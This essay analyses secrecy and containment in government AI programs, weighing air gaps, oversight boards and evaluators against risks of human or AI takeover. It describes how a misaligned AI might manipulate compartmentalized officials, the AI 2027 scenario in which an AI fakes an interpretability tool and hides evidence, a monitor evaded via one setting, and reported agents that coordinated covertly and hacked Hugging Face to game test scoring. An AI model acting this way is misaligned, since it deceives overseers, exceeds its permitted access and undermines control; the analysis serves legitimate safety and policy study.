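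Secrecy can limit who is able to judge the government's own safety checks, as with the White House's framework for testing frontier models. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and 27 other groups from left and right asked President Trump to publish the framework. They accepted that he might have to withhold some parts, but wanted to know its standards, requirements and structure. They argued that confidential priority access to frontier models gives the government power to restrict what the public can use, and that Congress needs the full framework to write good laws. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the framework was still unpublished. Outsiders did not know which models it covered or who was allowed to read it. The tests may still be good, and publishing every detail might help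 companies train their models to pass, but outsiders had no way to judge the tests' quality.

### One project or several

A government can also lose well-informed critics by merging rival AI projects into one. Forethought compares having a single Western AGI project with having several, and a single project could in principle be open. But Aschenbrenner and, separately, Harris and Harris describe projects that would be both centralized and secret.

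In their comparison, Hadshar and Davidson expect centralizing to concentrate power in several ways. The surviving project would have more resources than any of its former rivals, and fewer outsiders would have both the skill and the incentive to expose malpractice. Competition can reward companies for scrutinizing each other's systems, publishing safety research and making products that customers trust, and a monopoly would lose those rewards. It would also have less reason to sell its best AI widely and cheaply, which would leave everyone else weaker in comparison. It would probably work more closely with the government, too. Several companies have to share the president's attention, but a single project could have all of it, along with the state's resources. The project and the government would then become less independent of each other.

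Rules could offset some of this, such as requiring the project to share its models or keeping it out of politics. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would be robust. Companies with competitors have to sell good products to survive, but a monopoly would share its AI only as long as somebody enforced the rules. They ask what would make the project respect its checks and balances once it became hugely powerful.

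They find it unclear how centralizing would affect racing. It would end most of the competition between Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Pooling computing power could give the United States a longer lead over China, and with it more time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might centralize too, and bureaucracy or lost innovation might slow the American project. Politicians who had promoted the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to order a pause.

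The effect on security is also unclear. A single project's defenses might keep out weaker thieves but not China, which has the skill to get in and would have more reason to try.

Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralizing AI development is "probably net bad" because of the risks from power concentration. They are very uncertain about this, but much surer that nobody should be confident centralizing would be good. They also think that how well a project is run matters more than how many projects there are. Their analysis is therefore a weak argument against central projects in general, but a stronger one against secret ones. Competing projects can expose each other's faults only if they can see them, so secrecy between projects would remove much of the benefit of having several.

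### Mistaken trust and deliberate seizure

Kokotajlo fears both AI takeover and human takeover, and the same small group is responsible in each case. Containment reduces only the risk of AI takeover.

If the five officials mistakenly trust an AI that has a goal of its own, the air gap still prevents it from copying itself abroad or hiring help online, which gives people more time to discover the problem. If the AI instead does exactly what the five want, and they want to stay in power, it has no reason to escape, because the officials take its plans out of the building themselves. The air gap doesn't hinder them, and it may help them by keeping comparable AI away from their opponents. Limits on what the AI may control could slow the officials down, but they may be the ones who set those limits.

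A human takeover can happen without anyone planning it from the start. In one of Kokotajlo's examples, leaders who made reckless decisions in secret worry that they will be tried if they give up power, so they ask their AIs how to avoid it. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, list exclusive access to powerful AI as one of three risk factors for a coup. The other two are AIs loyal to an institution's leaders and AIs with secret loyalties.

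This danger would remain even if alignment were solved. Cotra (2026), in *Could a company overpower nations?*, imagines militaries that depend wholly on AI. She thinks the situation would be extremely precarious even without misalignment, though if the AIs on both sides were misaligned, they might also cooperate to disempower both governments. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a post shared from Forethought's newsletter, gives a 23 percent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what the people controlling it intend.

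The figure comes from gut estimates and a simple model, so its exact value means little, but how the risk divides up is more informative. Most of the risk involves a head of government. Routes that involve only the leader of an AI company add up to about 8 percent, mainly because the company's own government could see it growing too powerful and stop it. A secret government program has no such outside authority watching it. One of the two largest routes is a democratic head of government allying with a leading AI company, which is close to the alliance Kokotajlo describes.

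The distinction matters for choosing precautions, because an air gap can stop an AI from acting without its users but can't stop the users themselves. Some people doubt that the distinction is worth making. *New 80k problem profile*, a post about extreme power concentration, records two of their objections: most takeovers would involve both humans and AIs seeking power, and most of the future's value would be lost whichever ended up in charge. Kokotajlo himself makes the distinction less clear when he counts an AI that faithfully reflects its makers' vices as misaligned. These are fair points about how a takeover would look and how bad it would be, but they matter less for choosing precautions.

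### Is AI takeover bad enough to justify concentration?

Someone could accept all of this and still choose secrecy, because AI takeover might be so much more likely or so much worse than human takeover that a government should tolerate concentrated power to prevent it. AI takeover could leave no survivors, whereas people living under a dictatorship might one day end it.

Hadshar and Davidson list this as one of the main ways their judgment could be wrong. They doubt it, but they haven't modeled it. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10 percent, and note that many people's estimates are higher. The researchers Harris and Harris surveyed typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10 to 80 percent. These estimates are of somewhat different things, but anyone who finds the researchers' answers more believable has a reason to worry less about concentration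 of authority, relative to AI takeover, than Hadshar and Davidson do.

Critics can reply that concentration also makes AI takeover more likely, because a smaller group is more likely to miss misalignment. If each person independently has a small chance of noticing a fault, just as each has a small chance of leaking, two thousand people are far more likely to catch it than forty. A government that excludes qualified people to prevent leaks therefore also lowers the chance that someone will notice a fault. Kokotajlo estimates that his openness measures would bring 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower to the study of safety cases and the models themselves.

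Observers are not really independent, however, so a simple headcount overstates the benefit of adding more. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, says that AIs increasingly recognize when people are testing them, so tests will soon reveal almost nothing about how they will act in new situations. The reasoning that models write out is also becoming less informative, and their growing skill at hacking could help them destroy evidence. The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 had apparently received some alignment training and reasonable-looking scores on alignment tests. If an AI can game a test, two thousand people reading the results learn no more than forty would. Extra observers help most when they can examine other evidence, such as internal logs or records of past incidents.

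Outsiders rarely get that access, even at companies that aren't running secret programs. Kokotajlo told the senators that OpenAI had several rogue groups of AI agents, but that it let METR investigate only one incident and spend only six days on its premises. A classified program could allow outsiders much less access.

An air gap still restrains a misaligned AI when everyone believes the AI is safe, but only as long as officials keep the AI isolated. Aschenbrenner himself proposes relaxing the isolation as developers become more confident in the AI's safety. If a small group is mistakenly confident, it will remove the barrier itself.

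## Why closing machine channels makes human channels more valuable

If a government closes a misaligned AI's machine channels, such as network links and tools, any influence the AI still has goes through people. Officials keep the AI in order to act on what it tells them, so they could carry out its plans without ever removing the air gap.

The substitution argument is that closing a contained AI's machine channels shifts its influence onto the person who acts on its output. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that anyone could make an AI harmless by burying its computers in a dozen meters of concrete and letting nobody near them. Such an AI would be "safe, but useless". A government pays for an AI because it wants analysis, designs or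 advice, and somebody has to act on them. Any useful contained AI therefore has at least one human channel.

Closing machine channels can make an official more valuable to a misaligned AI without increasing what the AI can achieve. Let V(*S*) be the most that the AI could achieve with a set of channels *S*. Removing a channel gives the AI no new options, so V can't go up. But more may now depend on one official, *h*, whose importance to the AI is V(*S*) − V(*S* without *h*). This difference is small if the AI is online, because it can hire a contractor if the official refuses to help. If the official is its only channel, the difference is everything the AI could achieve.

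The substitution argument therefore shows that containment is incomplete, but not that it backfires. Containment would backfire only if isolation also changed how people deal with the AI. Secrecy can cause such changes, for example by leading people to trust the AI more, give it more important work or check its answers with fewer colleagues.

### Alice does what the AI says

Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice. Its makers hope to get technology through her that no human could have invented, but to build it, Alice has to do many things she doesn't fully understand. Yudkowsky and Soares write that she then serves as the AI's arms and legs.

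Alice follows the AI's instructions because that is her job, and if she stopped, the project would get nothing from the AI. This applies even if she is loyal, careful and immune to flattery. Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently smart AI probably could talk her into letting it out, but their argument doesn't depend on persuasion, as people often assume it does. They don't expect inspection to save her either, because checking a superintelligence's invention for hidden functions would be like trying to understand a machine built by an advanced alien race with a strong incentive to trick you.

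How much safety Alice loses by letting a contained AI affect the world depends on what she asks it for, so their conclusion that people who do this lose the safety of containment is too sweeping. If she wants a mathematical proof, a computer can check every step, and the AI's motives hardly matter. If she wants it to find a software flaw, she can test whether the flaw is real. She is at much greater risk when she asks for a new machine or medicine whose full effects nobody can predict.

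The five officials ask for advice on budgets, targets and appointments. Unlike Alice with her blueprints, they understand every sentence they read, but the advice can be just as hard to check. An official can follow the whole argument for promoting a general without knowing that the AI left out a better candidate. A bad appointment may take years to show, and nobody sees how the other candidate would have done.

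Yudkowsky and Soares find the boxing debate rather quaint now. AI companies connect their models to the internet as fast as they can, because connected models make more money. Classified networks are one of the few places where people still box an AI, so the debate applies more directly there than to a commercial chatbot.

### What the AI box wager tested

Yudkowsky had tested much earlier whether an AI could talk its way out. In 2002 he played the part of an AI in a private text chat with a volunteer gatekeeper, who only had to keep refusing to release it for at least two hours. He won both of that year's games. According to the rules he published at the time, he would have paid the gatekeeper $10 or $20 if he had lost. *If Anyone Builds It* instead describes a $20 bet in which only the gatekeeper could lose money. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and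 losing two.

Neither player may reveal what happened in the chat, and Yudkowsky himself calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". We can learn little from them about how officials would behave if the consequences were real. The rules are more useful because they show which defenses the game left out. The gatekeeper has sole power to release the AI and may not talk to friends or insist on a committee. If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. The AI player also decides the result of any test the gatekeeper runs.

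A commenter on *I played as AI in AI Box and it was generally frustrating*, a post by someone who played the AI and lost, objects that a sensible person would sleep on a real AI's request and run it past other smart people. An official in a small compartment can sleep on the request, but she can't discuss it with anyone outside the compartment.

The rules also leave out Alice. Suppose the gatekeeper accepts the blueprint for a tiny factory, or lets the AI send requests to websites. A real AI could obviously use either to escape, but the gatekeeper can still win the game, because they never agreed to release it.

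Yudkowsky suggested variants that more closely resemble a government program, though he didn't have time to run them. In one, several gatekeepers can free the AI only by acting together. The AI can speak to each of them in secret, and each can tell the others the truth about the conversation or lie. Results from that game would be more relevant to a group of people with security clearances than the two wins in 2002 are.

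### Which people are worth influencing

A person's value to a misaligned AI depends on how much authority she has, how readily she trusts its advice, and how freely other people can check what it told her. A crude estimate of that value is her authority times the chance that she acts on bad advice times the chance that nobody catches the mistake in time. By this estimate, a president who ignores the AI has no value to it, and neither does a clerk who trusts it completely but can't approve anything.

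Isolating an AI can raise trust in it without good reason. Officials may feel safer relying on a system that sits behind armed guards and has passed secret tests, but the guards don't make its advice honest. A good record has a similar effect, since users who have seen the AI be right about a hundred small matters will probably check its advice less carefully on a large one.

A public chatbot might have a million ordinary users, while a classified adviser might have five senior ones. Most of the chatbot's users have little power beyond voting, spending their own money and influencing a few friends. If the chatbot slants its answers on some subject, users can post them, journalists can ask the same question a thousand times, and rival companies have a reason to point out the difference. The chatbot also has trouble telling which users are testing it. The adviser can get to know all five of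 its users, including their ambitions, their quarrels and the arguments that work on each of them. Any of them may be able to move billions of dollars or thousands of soldiers. If the adviser slants an answer, perhaps only the few engineers who read the logs could notice.

A public chatbot gives a misaligned AI far more people to recruit from than a secret government program does, so the AI is more likely to find someone who will rent a server without asking why. That helper is of little use to an AI behind an air gap, which can't send a copy of itself to the server, but the air gap doesn't make an official who can sign an order any less useful.

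A classified network with a million users would fall in between. Most users would have only modest authority, but they couldn't post a strange answer online to ask whether anyone else had seen the same thing.

### Compartments can hide more from people than from the AI

Suppose the same AI advises one official on a secret weapon, a second official on secret negotiations and a third on the budget that pays for both. Each official sees only their own part of this work, but the AI sees all of it. It could mislead the first two by telling the weapons official that the negotiators expect to fail and telling the negotiator that the weapon is almost ready. In an open department, a phone call between them would expose the deception. Here, they might not know that each other's programs exist, and repeating what the AI said could itself be a security breach.

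The AI wouldn't have to lie. On a network like this, even an honest AI has to withhold whatever a user isn't cleared to know, so users learn to expect gaps in its answers. A misaligned AI could hide a self-serving omission among the required ones.

The government could instead run a separate copy for each compartment, with no shared memory. Then no copy would have access to secrets from outside its users' compartment, and none could play officials in different compartments off against each other. Overseers could also put the same question to several copies and compare the answers, much as police question suspects separately. Compartments provide this safety benefit when they apply to the AI as well as to the staff. But they would also make the AI less useful, because one reason to use an AI in secret work is that it can connect facts from separate files.

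Separate copies of the AI come from the same training, so if one is misaligned, the others probably are too, and they may all slant their advice in the same direction without communicating. Comparing their answers would expose conflicting lies but could miss a shared bias. Someone also needs clearance to see the answers from every compartment, or else the separate copies protect the secrets without helping anyone evaluate the AI.

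### The oversight committee in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a story in which officials try both approaches on a misaligned AI. Because it is fiction, it can illustrate how oversight might fail but can't be evidence that oversight would fail. The AI Futures Project drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and feedback from more than 100 people, but it admits that guessing such an AI's strategy is like predicting the moves of a much better chess player.

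In the story, an American company called OpenBrain limits full knowledge of its best AI to an "elite silo" of the immediate team, company leaders, security staff and a few dozen government officials. Chinese spies have also infiltrated the silo. By September 2027 the company has a misaligned system called Agent-4, which doesn't try to escape from its data center because it has little to gain. As long as it looks aligned, people will keep giving it more responsibility and let it design its successor.

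Researchers find inconclusive signs of misalignment, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. After the outcry, the government sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government representatives. Worried researchers ask it to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Others reply that the evidence is weak and that a Chinese rival is only two months behind. The chief executive suggests a compromise, with more safety training and monitoring but almost no loss of speed.

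In one ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and quick fixes remove the warning signs but not the problem. Agent-4 designs Agent-5, which can read the company's internal messages, knows what evidence would alarm the committee, and makes sure that none appears. Agent-5 also builds a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts, which is accurate in every test case but falsely reports that Agent-5's own thoughts are harmless. The committee responds by giving Agent-5 more autonomy.

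Cabinet officials, military leaders and powerful members of Congress then start to consult Agent-5, most of them for hours a day. Separate clusters of copies handle classified work on extra-secure machines and are specially trained to keep secrets, but Agent-5 has created loopholes that let them pass useful secrets to the other copies. It also brokers favors by telling a user what a senator wants and suggesting that the senator might cooperate in return. People could probably still switch Agent-5 off at this stage, but they no longer want to.

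Kokotajlo and colleagues avoid assuming that an AI could talk anyone into anything. They say the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is believable for the politics, since the committee already thinks things are probably fine and fears losing to China. But no ordinary lobbyist builds the instruments that a regulator uses to inspect the lobbyist's client, and the committee's failure depends less on Agent-5's persuasiveness than on its control of the evidence.

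In the AI Futures Project's other ending, public pressure and their own fears lead the members to vote 6–4 for slowing down. They lock the memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 share, so the copies can communicate only in English messages that weaker AIs can read. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, which gives it five times as much alignment expertise. The researchers isolate older versions of Agent-4 and ask each the same questions about its research. The versions all give the same simple excuse, that the work is too complicated for humans, but contradict each other when the researchers press for details. The company then has enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down.

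The same committee gets opposite results from the same AI because of a difference of two votes. When the committee votes to slow down, it gets evidence not prepared by Agent-4, from newcomers and from copies of Agent-4 that give conflicting accounts. Both endings also depend on the leak. If the secret had stayed inside the silo, there would have been no public outcry, and company leaders might have settled the matter among themselves.

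One objection to the happier ending is that a clever enough AI might have stopped the committee from locking the memory. Possible explanations are that Agent-4 is much better at research than at politics, or that the members made the decision where it couldn't observe them. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a later scenario from the AI Futures Project, does not assume that the company shuts Agent-4 down.

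The slowdown committee later lets all its members, along with their staff and AI assistants, read the logs of everyone's conversations with the AI. A real secret program could copy this rule, which would make it harder for an AI to tell each member a different story and for a member to get the AI's help in plotting against the others. The rule wouldn't restrain a committee whose members all wanted to keep power for themselves.

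### Making people harder to use

Vermeer and Heitzenrater accept that people are a weak point. They call humans "side channels", a term security engineers use for ways around a protection, such as working out a secret key from a chip's power use instead of breaking the encryption. But they don't think an AI could count on persuasion, because an attempt might fail and expose the AI.

Besides requiring several people to authorize an action, a government could use a shared-secret scheme. For example, it could split a password among five officials so that any three can reconstruct it but any two learn nothing about it. An AI that wanted the password would have to win over three officials without alarming any of them. Requiring more officials lowers its chances, provided that they judge independently.

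*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary skeptical of much of the RAND paper, finds this part stronger than the rest. It expresses uncertainty about the paper's claim that defenders could leave AIvan with only a "vanishingly small chance of success", but calls it exciting if true. It also doubts the technical barriers, partly because someone under an AI's influence could open a shielded room or hand over an encryption key. It favors governments giving fewer people access to dangerous weapons and vital infrastructure, and requiring an AI to convince a longer chain of people. Secrecy usually reduces access without lengthening the chain. Even in a program with only five members, an AI would need to persuade just one if any of them could act alone.

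Requiring several signatures works best for definite acts such as copying the weights, connecting a network or releasing a weapon, because a rule can name the act and list who must approve it. Advice is much harder to regulate, because no rule can pick out the moment when an official starts to see a problem the AI's way. If five officials consult the same AI before they vote, their five votes may reflect a single opinion. The RAND reply is therefore a good answer to the worry that the AI will talk a gatekeeper into releasing it, but a weaker answer to the worry about Alice. Extra signatures would add more protection if some of the signers got their information from sources other than the AI.

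A small circle is easier to train and watch, however. Five people can practice against an AI that instructors have told to manipulate them. They can agree never to consult the real one alone, and a reviewer can read every word of their conversations with it. Nobody could do this for a million users. But vetted officials have spied on their own governments before, so these precautions can reduce the risk without removing it.

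## The case that the two effects can be separated

Some people who want to keep a powerful AI behind an air gap would restrict access to its weights and machines but let many more people see its test results, learn what it can do and read its safety case. In some proposals, those people could also refuse consent to the next step.

David Pozen's law review article *Deep Secrecy* (2010) classifies government secrets by how many people know of them, what sorts of people know, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret is deep when a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something, and shallow when the public understands which information it isn't getting. The weights of OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos are a fairly shallow secret, since the laboratory has announced that the model runs there on a classified network. The five officials' adviser is a deep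 secret, but either system can be kept behind an air gap.

To reduce the concentration of authority without weakening containment, a measure has to let more people see what the program is doing, or refuse to take part in it, while giving the AI no new way to influence people. Publishing a test score does this, but letting outsiders type questions into the model doesn't, because the AI could influence anyone who reads its answers.

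### Publishing the evidence while guarding the weights

Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project contains the most open of these proposals. A company whose models passed certain benchmark scores would publish its best internal results on every important capability. It would also keep an up-to-date safety case online, take public comments on it and let employees criticize it on social media without asking permission. The company would give at least ten thousand outside researchers monitored access to every model it still used internally, so they could look for faults and study alignment. The weights and code would stay secret. Kokotajlo wanted chief executives to promise these measures and governments to require them.

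He admits the same small group would still make the decisions, though more people would join the debate beforehand. Outsiders could see the program but could not refuse anything.

The capability reports and the safety case are compatible with an air gap, but access for ten thousand researchers isn't. The researchers would need a network connection to the model, which would give a misaligned AI ten thousand people to try to recruit. Monitoring would reduce that danger, but this part of the plan still trades some containment for more scrutiny. A government that wanted both could bring fewer researchers to the machine.

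Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, propose a similar arrangement for companies, in which outside evaluators would work in the developer's offices, on its laptops, with the same access as its senior safety researchers. METR tried this at Anthropic in March 2026, when one evaluator spent three weeks attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal AI agents. The evaluator found that changing a single setting mislabeled an agent's traffic, so the monitors missed it. METR said the flaw was "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

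Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site is also more secure than remote testing, which can expose login credentials over the internet. On-site work suits an air-gapped building, which already has guards, vetting and controlled devices. They want evaluators to publish detailed reports at least every quarter. The developer could remove sensitive details but not embarrassing findings, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Even a heavily redacted report would reveal the existence of an unacknowledged government program, so the government would have to accept keeping only the program's details secret.

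### A board that can say no

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, by Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, proposes a design for a government project but takes no position on whether there should be one. The data centers would be air-gapped, and Congress would give a civilian board of technical experts the legal power to block the project's work. A supermajority of the board would have to approve a safety case from the technical teams before they train a model, after the main stage of training, before they use the model internally and before they give it access to more systems or data. The last requirement protects the air gap, because officials could not connect the AI to another network on their own.

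The closest models for Hastings-Woodhouse's AI board are two nuclear regulators. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board has up to five experts, appointed by the president and confirmed by the Senate, and no more than three may belong to one party. The Energy Department must let that board into its nuclear facilities and respond to its recommendations, but can reject them. The AI board's decisions would be binding, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's.

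Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board to technical safety as far as possible, partly to stop it from becoming too powerful itself. But the board might then have no grounds to object if the AI were perfectly obedient and the project's leaders meant to use it against their opponents. The design therefore guards against an AI takeover much better than against a human one. She recommends planning for a power grab inside the project, but treats the wider problem of concentrated power as outside her scope.

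Two further internal teams would check the work. An audit team would assess whether staff followed the safety rules and whether the rules were adequate. A special inspector general with technical expertise could lead it. Existing law already lets the Pentagon's inspector general obtain agency records and hear whistleblowers. Its findings go to Congress twice a year and then, with secret material removed, to the public. A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each checkpoint. Its members would have no say in managing the risks, because having to weigh danger against progress may distort their estimates.

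Any member of the technical staff could also trigger a short halt to training through a designated colleague, and longer halts would need more senior approval. This colleague would have no contact with the model while on duty, so the model couldn't talk them out of a halt. The air gap rules out a remote off switch, so even the president would have to order a halt through this person.

### Congress, civilian agencies and partners the government needs

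Deeks would change much less about how a program works. Her *Regulating National Security AI Like Covert Action?* (2023) proposes a law based on the one for covert operations. Before an agency used a high-risk AI tool, the president would have to sign an "AI Determination" that describes the tool, names the agencies that may use it, and finds it necessary, lawful and worth the risk. The president would notify certain committees of Congress soon afterward and keep them "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. In the lecture that Carnegie Mellon University reported, Deeks said that people usually agree on procedures more easily than on substance.

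The law would cover tools that pose a significant risk to life, or whose exposure could seriously damage foreign or military relations. That would include an AI that chose targets but might exclude one that advised on budgets and appointments, even though a misaligned AI could gain a great deal by steering appointments. Deeks also suggests banning high-risk uses that are likely to influence American politics or public opinion, which would address one route to a human takeover. But the public would learn nothing from the determinations, and the committees could stop a tool only by persuading the rest of Congress to act.

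In Just Security, Deeks also proposes a joint congressional committee on AI with permanent expert staff. Patel doubts that legislators and their staff could evaluate the information they received, and is more interested in another of Deeks's ideas, an expert board with access to classified information. The existing Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board could be the model, though it would need a much larger mission and budget. Patel also points out that the government has published redacted opinions from its secret surveillance court, so it can probably disclose more about its AI than people assume.

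Another of Deeks's proposals, in *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), relies on outsiders whom the government already needs. It treats technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies as stand-ins for a public that can't see the secrets. These groups learn part of a secret because they have expertise, data or territory that the government wants, and they can object without leaking by withholding their help. Two allies have limited their help in this way without needing a law that gave them a veto. Britain shared some intelligence in Iraq only on condition that the United States treated detainees humanely, and Germany refused to supply intelligence that would let the United States kill German nationals.

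Anton Leicht's *Locked Down* (2026) starts from the belief that the American government will take control of frontier AI, one reasonable security measure at a time. Leicht worries that classification reinforces itself, because once the important information is secret, intelligence agencies can argue that only they know enough to act, and no outsider can show they are wrong.

Leicht wants civilian agencies to stay involved and Congress to pass a law soon. He favors the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Trahan and Obernolte, which provides for outside evaluators. He also wants stronger protection for whistleblowers and an incident investigator like the National Transportation Safety Board, which can demand evidence but doesn't regulate anyone. If outside evaluators become better at testing models than the National Security Agency, he argues, the government will find it harder to justify moving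 all the testing inside. These measures would limit how far secrecy spreads, but he doesn't say exactly what should stay secret.

| Proposal | What stays secret | Who gets to see | Who gains power to refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public reports and outside researchers | Weights and code | Everyone; researchers can also query the models | Nobody |
| On-site evaluators | Weights, methods and redacted findings | Evaluators, and the public through their reports | Nobody |
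| Expert board and auditors | Most of the project | Board, auditors and risk monitors; others see redacted reports | The board |
| Framework statute | Everything, from the public | Committees of Congress | The president, tool by tool |
| Secrecy surrogates | Whatever the government doesn't need to share | Companies, states and allies | Each partner, over its own help |
| Civilian agencies and outside evaluators | No fixed line | Civilian agencies, Congress and evaluators | Depends on the law |

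### What an extra reader can leak

Every proposal gives more people access, and any of them may leak, but only what they have seen. If each person again has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking in a year, adding a five-member board and twenty auditors to a program of forty people raises the yearly risk of at least one leak from about 4 percent to about 6 percent. None of the added people needs a copy of the weights. With ten thousand researchers, a leak is almost certain, so a project should show them only information whose publication it could tolerate.

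Outside researchers might also give away a model's abilities without anyone leaking a document. Leicht expects security officials to worry about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on the answers of a better one. A rival who got into the pool of ten thousand could try this, and monitoring might catch it only after the rival had collected many answers.

The evidence on smaller groups is mildly reassuring. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) rates leaks by evaluators as unlikely but possible. As safeguards, Charnock and colleagues suggest dividing duties among evaluators, screening what leaves the building, and barring evaluators from joining a competitor for a time. They note that an evaluator under such rules may in some respects pose less risk than an employee who can move straight to a rival. As of 2020, Deeks had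 found no high-profile leaks by secrecy surrogates, although a government has reasons to keep such leaks quiet.

Kokotajlo goes further, arguing that China will learn most of the secret information anyway through spying and hacking. He adds that the arguments in a safety case wouldn't help China race faster, and that Stalin knew more about the Manhattan Project than Congress did. He warns that project leaders and the White House will tend to exaggerate the harm from openness.

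The reply is strong when applied to a program's existence and general capabilities, which many people have to know about and which leave traces in budgets and construction. It is weaker for technical methods, because small compartments might keep some methods from a rival, and Soviet spies made their greatest contribution by stealing methods. It also doesn't apply to terrorists, who don't have intelligence services like China's. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn things sooner through publication.

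He doesn't discuss the AI as a possible reader. A published safety case that explained how the monitors work could end up in the next model's training data, and that model might then learn what to avoid. The project could publish the argument and the test results but share the details of the monitoring only with the board and the auditors.

### Rules that a powerful project could drop

Most of these proposals rely on rules that a powerful project could abandon. Hadshar and Davidson raise this doubt about rules for a single AGI project in their comparison for Forethought, where they call such checks "a matter of policy, not competitive survival".

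Voluntary arrangements are the easiest to drop. A chief executive can break a promise, and according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), each developer still decides how much access outsiders get to its frontier models. Charnock and colleagues mention contracts that would let a developer withdraw before the evaluators publish. They want evaluators to take serious concerns to a government body as a last resort. In a government program, that body might belong to the same administration as the people it was supposed to restrain.

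Laws are harder to undo, because Congress would have to repeal them, but a president could still break them in secret. Deeks's statute is especially vulnerable to this because its process starts with determinations signed by the president. If the president were part of an attempted human takeover, those determinations might be false or never reach Congress. Hastings-Woodhouse's board is a stronger check because other people have to vote before the project can proceed, so leaders who ignored it would do so in front of people who knew the rules.

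Secrecy surrogates have influence because the government needs them, not because a rule requires it to listen. Deeks accepts that their influence will fade if the government stops needing them. The Pentagon showed how this can happen when it moved most of its classified work to other suppliers after its dispute with Anthropic. A more capable AI could reduce the need further by doing the work of the companies' engineers and the allies' analysts, so the government would need its partners least when the AI was most dangerous.

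A government could make some checks harder to drop by building them into the equipment. Hastings-Woodhouse discusses AI chips that would run only with a valid license, as a way to enforce export rules and treaties. If an outside body issued the licenses, the project's leaders would have to bypass the license requirement or replace the chips before they could ignore that body. She doesn't suggest using the chips this way, and a RAND report she cites estimates that the technology could take several years to develop and deploy.

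Leicht concedes that none of his measures is "government-proof" against determined opponents, but he thinks most officials aren't trying to seize power and would be glad to share the job of managing AI. This is a reasonable answer when the danger is an honest mistake, because officials who wrongly trust a misaligned AI have no particular wish to abolish the board, and the board may correct them. The answer is poor when officials want to keep power for themselves, so the objection that the measures can be revoked counts mostly against them as protection from a human takeover. It also counts against them as protection from a misaligned AI if the AI has already persuaded well-meaning officials that the checks are a waste of time.

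### Reviewers who need the program

A reviewer who depends on a program for access, income or a future job has reasons to go easy on it. Deeks acknowledges that this applies to her surrogates. Companies may hold back to protect their government contracts or to keep receiving early warnings about threats, and some of their staff used to work for the intelligence agencies. Patel is more skeptical of AI companies, because they have been urging the government to use their products for national security and warning it against regulation.

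On-site evaluators face the same pressure, since they work beside the people they assess. Charnock and colleagues suggest rotating them, making them disclose conflicts of interest, and having off-site colleagues review their findings. Bank supervision and nuclear power use similar safeguards, but those fields have more people to draw on. Few people are qualified to evaluate AI developers, and each new evaluator has to learn the developer's systems from the beginning. In a secret program, the off-site colleagues would also need clearance, which the government could refuse or withdraw.

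The shortage of experts also makes the proposals less independent of each other than they look. Hastings-Woodhouse names METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, as sources of board members. Both also supplied the evaluators who investigated OpenAI's agents after the Hugging Face break-in. A project could have a board, an audit team and on-site evaluators and still rely on a small group of people who had worked together for years and shared the same assumptions.

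Reviewers can also depend on AI. The OpenAI incident involved so much material that METR and Redwood had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. On an isolated network, the only AI able to read millions of log entries might be the one under investigation or a copy of it. The reviewers would need to bring in a different model, which the project would have to allow.

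Scientists who read a published safety case don't need the program's approval, but they can't inspect its logs or question its staff. On-site evaluators can do both but may be reluctant to report what they find. Together, the two groups could partly make up for each other's weaknesses. If the safety case is public, outside scientists can list the questions that the evaluators ought to answer, and will notice if a quarterly report leaves one out.

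## Does isolation hold in practice?

All of these proposals isolate the AI and assume the isolation works. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each discovered that their models had broken into other organizations' computers from test environments that were supposed to have no internet access. The record is longer for classified and industrial networks, where attackers have crossed real air gaps.

### The OpenAI agents that reached Hugging Face

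In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could exploit known software flaws. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, and the other was an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent. The company launched tens of thousands of agents, each in its own closed workspace with no direct internet connection. It had turned off the safeguards that its customers' versions have, to measure the models' full abilities.

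Some of the test's 898 tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of them have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat. They weren't supposed to have any contact with each other, but they all installed software from the same internal service, and they worked out how to leave messages there.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board between July 8 and 13, and more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90 percent of the 533 that had already been on the board for at least four hours. METR concluded that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so that they could fool the scoring program, and cared less about stealing answers. The agents recognized that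 the attack was unethical and outside their task, but joined anyway to help the others.

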